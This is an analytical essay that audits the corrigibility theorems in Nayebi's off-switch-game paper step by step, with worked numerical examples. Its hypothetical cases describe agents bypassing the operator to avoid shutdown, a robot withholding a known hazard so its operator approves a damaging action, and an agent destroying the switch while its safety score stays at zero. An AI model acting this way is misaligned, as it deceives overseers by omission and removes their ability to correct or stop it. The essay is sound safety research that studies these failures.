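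## How to audit a result, shown on a theorem about corrigible agents

A reader who wants to rely on a safety theorem can audit it in six steps:

1. Write the intended claim in terms of real things, such as doors, people and files.
2. Write the proved claim, using the definitions in the paper instead of the wording of its abstract.
3. For each quantity that stands in for a real one, find out who observes it, whose probabilities it uses and what it averages over.
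4. Mark every premise as proved, measured, measurable or unmeasurable.
5. Find numbers that satisfy all the premises at once, and put them into the conclusion.
6. Look for a case in which every premise holds and the intended claim is false.

For the factory robot, the intended claim is about the door, but the proved claim is about the sensor reading. The engineer proved what the two-line program does and measured the sensor's miss rate in trials, so that rate is an average over the conditions on those days. Nobody has measured the effect of a year's dust, although it could be measured. The sensor's half-second delay provides the case for step 6.

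Premises about every possible situation are the hardest to mark, because testing can refute them with a single counterexample but can't confirm them. Unless someone can prove such a premise, it belongs with the unmeasurable ones.

Engineers already use several of these steps. Step 5 resembles a safeguard used in model checking, where software tests whether a finite model of a system obeys a rule. The rule "the system eventually answers every request" holds in a model where nobody makes a request. Engineers call this a vacuous pass and guard against it by having the software produce a run in which somebody makes a request and gets an answer. A theorem is also vacuously true if no system can satisfy its premises.

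For step 4, the developers of the verified operating-system kernel seL4 publish a list of what their proof assumes, including that the hardware works correctly. Safety-critical industries go further and write *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A premise without evidence then shows up as a gap in the argument.

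*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) lists four places where risk remains after a verifier accepts a safety proof: the verifier, the theory it uses, the mathematical definitions, and the match between the model and the deployed system. Mathematicians treat the first three as shared background and don't re-examine them for each theorem. The match with the deployed system needs checking each time, because an adversary will test it. In alignment papers, the definitions also need checking each time, because each paper usually writes its own.

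*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, is a good subject for an audit. Nayebi aims to prove that an AI will let people switch it off, and in the abstract calls the result "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". The proofs discussed here are from the July 2025 version, and the newest version is from February 2026.

### Five requirements and five scores

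Nate Soares and colleagues set out what a *corrigible* agent should do in 2015. Nayebi restates their five requirements:

- The agent shuts down when people press its shutdown button.
- It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
- It doesn't try to press the button itself or cause somebody else to press it.
- Any agents it creates also respect shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

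In a January 2026 talk on *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi explained why earlier proposals fall short. A large enough task reward can outweigh a penalty for resisting shutdown. An agent that is indifferent to shutdown has no reason to build successors that shut down, and it may commit itself to pressing the shutdown button when things go badly. The original off-switch game depends on the human being rational.

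Nayebi's agent plays a version of the partially observable off-switch game in which it can also send messages. In each round it can propose an action and wait for approval, act at once, or switch itself off. It maximizes a weighted total of five scores, which the paper calls utility heads:

| Score | Best value | Worst value | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting | −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | α1 = 200 |
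| Switch access | 0 if the predicted chance that the switch works is the same as if the agent had done nothing | −1 | α2 = 102 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every sentence it sends is true | −1 | α3 = 101 |
| Low impact | 0 if a list of other quantities is the same as if it had done nothing | −1 | α4 = 100 |
| Task | B | −B | α5 = 0.5 |

The list for the low-impact score is up to the designer. It might include the power supply, the chance that somebody can shut the agent down in the next step, and whether the agent's values have stayed the same. Let c be the size of the smallest penalty above zero that this score can give. The weights must decrease down the table and satisfy

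α1 > α3 + α4/2 + B × α5,

α3 > α4/2 + B × α5,

α4 > 2B × α5 / c.

The example weights satisfy all three conditions when B = 1 and c = 1, and the calculations below use them throughout.

Nayebi motivates the separate scores with a proof that an agent with a single reward can't meet all five requirements. The proof assumes that the reward is positive even in catastrophic states and that the agent can rewire itself to receive more than twice any ordinary reward. But the five scores add up to a single number, so separating them can't explain how the design avoids the problem. The design depends on the weights and the limit on the task score. Theorem 3, the paper's main result for many rounds, also assumes that each round's total stays within a fixed range, which rules out that kind of rewiring.

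### What Theorem 1 establishes

The intended claim is that people can stop or correct the AI even when its goals are wrong. According to Theorem 1, in a single round, every policy that maximizes the weighted total waits for approval, keeps the switch-access and low-impact scores at 0, sends only true messages, and maximizes the task score subject to those conditions.

The claim about waiting is correct, and a reader can check it with the example weights. Waiting earns 400 points more for deference than acting at once or switching off. If the agent sends the same message either way, the alternative can earn at most 102 + 100 + 1 = 203 points more for switch, impact and task combined. Waiting therefore scores at least 197 points higher overall.

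This calculation doesn't depend on what the human knows or how she decides, as Nayebi's talk points out. In Garber and colleagues' File Deletion game, where the best policy sometimes bypassed the user, Nayebi's agent always asks. It can also tell her which type of code it has, and the task score gives it a reason to do so. Telling her raises the expected payoff from 7/4 to 2.

This improves on the earlier results because Nayebi rewards deference directly, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to derive it from uncertainty about human preferences. The hard part is then building a system that actually maximizes these scores.

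### The switch as the agent sees it

The switch-access score is meant to keep the shutdown switch working. In the July 2025 version, the score was always 0 because the definition counted any state that followed a human's "off" command as a shutdown state, so a switch with a cut wire counted as working. The 2026 version corrects this by counting a state as a shutdown state only if the agent is actually off.

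The corrected score still compares two of the agent's own predictions. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that the switch's wire runs through the left wall. It can propose drilling into the right wall, get approval, destroy the switch and still score 0. The agent also gets no penalty for a switch that was broken from the start, because the switch would be broken even if the agent had done nothing.

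The correction also shows that the theorem needs another premise, that the agent always has a harmless action to propose. Suppose the agent's only possible action cuts the wire, the agent knows this, and the operator approves everything. Waiting is still the agent's best move, by the calculation above. The operator approves, the switch stops working, and the switch-access score is −1, although under Theorem 1 it should be 0 in every case that can arise. Nayebi's multi-round game allows a "do nothing" command, and requiring that this command always be available would be an easy fix.

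It would also show a drawback of the low-impact score. With the example weights, a proposal that changes anything on the list loses at least 100 points and can gain at most 1 from the task score, so the agent does better to propose nothing. The list would have to be short for the agent to be useful, and then it would protect little.

Nayebi suggests a variant that doesn't penalize changes up to a tolerance τ. But the score compares each step only with doing nothing at that step, so small changes can add up. If the list has one item and τ is 0.01, fifty rounds can lower that item from 1 to 0.5 without penalty.

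### True statements about a hidden state

The truthfulness score depends on the actual state of the world, which the agent can't see. The July 2025 proof takes a policy that sometimes lies and replaces each false sentence with a true one or with silence. An agent can do that only if it knows which of its sentences are false.

Suppose an operator approves a job only if the agent tells her that a shelf is sound, and the agent is 99.9% sure that it is. The task score is 1 if she approves and 0 if she refuses. Telling her gains 0.5 points from the task score. A false statement loses 2 × 101 = 202 points, so a 0.1% chance of one lowers the expected score by about 0.2 points. So the best policy is to tell her, even though the statement will be false one time in a thousand. Theorem 1 rules this out, so its claim about truthfulness doesn't follow from its premises.

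A weaker claim does hold in this example. The agent stays silent if the chance of error is above about 0.25%, and a larger weight on truthfulness would lower that threshold. If the agent instead put truthfulness ahead of the task whatever the amounts involved, it would never make a statement that might be false, though it could still report its own observations.

Silence always earns the full score, because an agent that sends no sentences has sent no false ones.

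### Average errors and errors everywhere

No developer can write these scores down exactly, so a real agent would have to learn them. The abstract covers scores "learned to mean-squared error ε", but Theorems 2 and 3 make the much stronger assumption that the learned total is within ε_model of the true one in *every* possible history.

The difference matters because optimization selects for the exceptions. Suppose the learned deference score is right except in one history in a million, where it gives +1 for acting without approval instead of −1. Its mean-squared error is only 0.000004, but the weighted total in that one history is wrong by 400 points. The warehouse robot that drove into a collapsed floor failed in the same way, with a model that was accurate almost everywhere.

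Theorem 2 extends the single-round result to imperfect agents. It uses three margins:

- Δ1 = 2α1 − 2α3 − α4 − 2B × α5 = 97
- Δ2 = 2α3 − α4 − 2B × α5 = 101
- Δ3 = c × α4 − 2B × α5 = 99

A failure means that the agent doesn't wait, lies or has an impact. The chance of failure is at most

(ε_ctrl + 4 × ε_model) × (1/Δ1 + 1/Δ2 + 1/Δ3),

where ε_ctrl is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one. With the example weights, the second bracket is about 0.03, so a combined error of 0.33 points keeps the bound at 1%. That is demanding but not absurd for a total that varies by hundreds of points. The bound inherits the gaps in Theorem 1, so it is most trustworthy for the claim about waiting.

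The definition of ε_ctrl involves another substitution. It measures the shortfall using the *true* scores, so it already includes any loss caused by errors in the learned scores, and the ε_model term is redundant. But a developer can compare policies only by the learned scores. A policy within ε′ of the best by the learned scores is within ε′ + 2 × ε_model of the best by the true scores. Replacing the first bracket with that sum gives a bound that uses the developer's own comparison and has a smaller constant.

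The main premises of Theorems 2 and 3 can now be marked. None counts as measured, because the paper reports no experiments.

| Premise | Mark |
|---|---|
| The weights satisfy the conditions | Proved, by arithmetic |
| The task score stays between −B and B | Proved, if the software enforces the limits |
| Shutting down has a value of at least zero on average | Measurable |
| The human stops the agent whenever she should expect its action to be worse than shutdown | Measurable in trials |
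| Agents created by the "spawn" command inherit the five scores | Proved, if the command copies them |
| The learned total is within ε_model in every history | Unmeasurable |
| The policy is within ε_ctrl of the best by the true scores | Unmeasurable |

The design relies on the premise about new agents to meet the fourth requirement, but that premise covers only one route. Nayebi's examples of possible actions also include "write", and an agent with permission to write files could produce a script that does the work of a new agent without inheriting anything.

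### Theorem 3 with numbers

Theorem 3 covers T rounds, with later rounds discounted by γ. Changing the agent's move in one round can affect everything that follows, so the proof allows for a worst-case later loss of

ε₀ = 2 × B_max × γ / (1 − γ),

where B_max = α1 + α2 + α3 + α4 + B × α5. All three margins must exceed ε₀. The third margin restricts γ severely:

1. Δ3 is less than α4, because c is at most 1.
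2. The weights α1, α2 and α3 are all larger than α4, so B_max is more than 4 × α4.
3. Therefore ε₀ is more than 8 × α4 × γ / (1 − γ).
4. Δ3 can exceed ε₀ only if 8γ / (1 − γ) is below 1, which means that γ is below 1/9.

The first margin lowers the limit on γ further. Δ1 exceeds ε₀ only if α1 is greater than α3 + α4/2 + ε₀/2. α4 must also exceed ε₀, so B_max is greater than 5ε₀, and the definition of ε₀ then gives γ < 1/11. If the low-impact score averages over three quantities and one of them can change without the others, c is at most 1/3 and the same argument gives γ < 1/29.

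Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor γ of 0.99. With γ below 1/11, a reward three rounds away counts for less than a thousandth of its value.

The July 2025 proof derives a limit of 1/3 for the third margin by raising α4 and counting only α4's own contribution to B_max, but the other three safety weights must also rise to stay above α4. For larger γ, the proof suggests clipping the rewards, which can't work when γ is 1/2 or more. If the clipped total lies between −K and K, a single round can gain at most 2K, while the possible later loss is 2K × γ / (1 − γ), which is at least 2K for these values of γ.

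Some numbers do satisfy the premises. With the example weights and γ = 0.05, B_max is 503.5 and ε₀ is 53, which is below all three margins. The chance of any failure in T rounds is then at most

ε_γ × [1/(97 − 53) + 1/(101 − 53) + 1/(99 − 53)] × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T − 1)),

where ε_γ = ε_ctrl + 4 × ε_model / (1 − γ). The sum in the last bracket is what the paper calls C_{T,1/γ}. For ten rounds at γ = 0.1, just outside the permitted range, it is 1,111,111,111. It grows as γ falls, and at γ = 0.05 it is about 540 billion.

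To keep the bound at 1% over ten rounds, ε_γ must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Even with perfect planning, the error in the learned total must then be at most about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ in every history. The total can reach about 300, and neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers of that size are about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ apart. The theorem therefore requires the learned scores to be about as accurate as the computer's arithmetic.

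A more careful proof couldn't remove this problem as long as ε_ctrl measures discounted value. At γ = 0.05, the tenth round is weighted by about 2 × 10⁻¹², so the worst possible behaviour in that round lowers the total by only about two billionths of a point. A policy that always acts without approval in round ten can therefore count as almost perfect. Discounting weakened the humanoid robot's bound in the same way.

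### The control meter and net benefit

The second part of Theorem 3 covers gradual loss of control, represented by a meter L that runs from 0 to 1. If the agent never fails in the sense above, the chance that L ever exceeds λ is at most exp(−λ² / 2T). For λ = 0.9 and T = 10 rounds, the bound is 96%.

Even that weak bound needs another premise, because none of the five scores measures L. If each approved action raises L by 0.2 and changes nothing on the low-impact list, the agent can wait and stay truthful in every round, and L still reaches 1 after five rounds. The July proof assumes that no action raises the expected value of L above what doing nothing would give. This assumption is part of the paper's definition of corrigibility, and the proof doesn't derive it from the scores. It also makes the exponential formula unnecessary, because an L that starts at 0 then never rises, since a quantity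 that can't be negative and has an expected value of 0 must be 0.

The third part is about *net human benefit*, which means that people do at least as well with the agent as they would by shutting it down immediately. Let g be the lowest expected task score while the agent behaves safely. Nayebi describes the bound as non-vacuous when g is at least B. Since B is the highest possible task score, this holds only if g equals B. The agent then always gets the highest score, and the permitted error is exactly zero. If g is lower, the theorem doesn't establish a benefit at any level of error. With g = 0.5, B = 1, γ = 0.05 and no errors, it guarantees only that people lose no more than 0.53 compared with shutdown.

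The weakness comes from comparing the agent's lowest score with the highest value shutdown could have. Defining g as the smallest expected *advantage* over shutdown would avoid this, provided an attentive human keeps that advantage from being negative.

The single-round version doesn't have this problem because it compares the agent's expected task score with zero. With g = 0.5 and B = 1, Theorem 2 gives an expected score of at least zero if the chance of failure is at most one third. The theorem relies on the human stopping the agent when she should. Nayebi proves that corrigibility alone doesn't make an agent beneficial. In the paper's example, the action is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1. A corrigible agent waits for the human, who approves everything, so the result is −2.

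### Shutdown as a loss of future points

Distant rewards affect deference even though it is a test of a single step, because an agent that is off makes no moves and the definition then gives it a deference score of 0. The limit on γ is therefore not only a defect of the proof.

In an example with ten rounds and γ = 0.9, the operator will switch the agent off in the first round if the agent asks, but will approve everything later if the agent gets that far. The other scores hardly differ between waiting and acting at once. If the agent waits, it earns 200 points for deference and then nothing. If it acts at once, it loses 200 points in the first round and then earns 200 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹), or about 1,100, for a total of about 900. The best policy therefore bypasses the operator, even though the agent has learned every score perfectly. The 100-round robot in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*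 ignored a shutdown order for much the same reason. Adam Gleave remarks there, about an earlier result, that "where there's a proof there's also an assumption", and here the assumption concerns the value of γ.

Designers could remove this incentive by giving the agent full safety scores for every round after a shutdown. If the agent can also always earn full safety scores by waiting with a harmless proposal, then acting without approval loses it 400 points in that round compared with behaving safely from then on. Only the task score can offset this loss, by at most 2B × α5 / (1 − γ) points over all later rounds. With the example weights and γ = 0.98, that is 50 points, so waiting is better by at least 350.

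The same comparison also works when planning is imperfect. If a policy's total true score is within one point of the best possible, the policy acts without approval in at most 0.34% of ten-round runs, because each run with an unapproved action loses at least 350 × 0.98⁹, or about 292 points. This repair covers only the claim about waiting, but it works for ordinary discount factors and doesn't need arithmetic-level accuracy.

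The July 2025 version of Nayebi's paper called the framework "implementable" and suggested a measurement for each score, such as the probability of a stop token for deference and tests of factual accuracy for truthfulness. It listed long tasks with tools, open-ended actions and automatically adjusting the weights as γ approaches 1 as open problems. Adjusting the weights can't satisfy Theorem 3 as it stands, because no weights satisfy it when γ is 1/11 or more. The 2026 version leaves out the suggested measurements, cautions that the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs" and names learning the scores as the next step.

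### A robot that waits and says nothing

Step 6 applies to Tong's warehouse robot, which has found a failing bracket that its operator can't see. Suppose this robot has Nayebi's five scores, and its task score rewards completed grasps and ignores damage. People want corrigible agents because task scores can contain mistakes like this. The robot proposes the grasp, waits and sends no message. The operator approves, and the shelf collapses. If the robot had mentioned the bracket, the operator would have refused and the robot would have lost half a point, so its best policy is to stay silent.

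If the shelf isn't on the low-impact list, the robot gets full safety scores because it waited, left the switch alone and sent no false sentence. The operator could have stopped it at any time, but nothing gave her a reason to. The premises and conclusions of Theorem 1 all hold, yet she can't correct the robot's mistaken goal.

Nayebi anticipates misleading messages and replies that the low-impact score blocks true statements that steer people towards irreversible outcomes. That works here if "the shelf is standing" is one of, say, three items on the list. Silence then leads to a loss of about 33 points, far more than the half point at stake, so the robot scores higher by warning her. But the proofs don't specify what goes on the list, so somebody has to think in advance of shelves and every other kind of damage that an operator might unknowingly approve.
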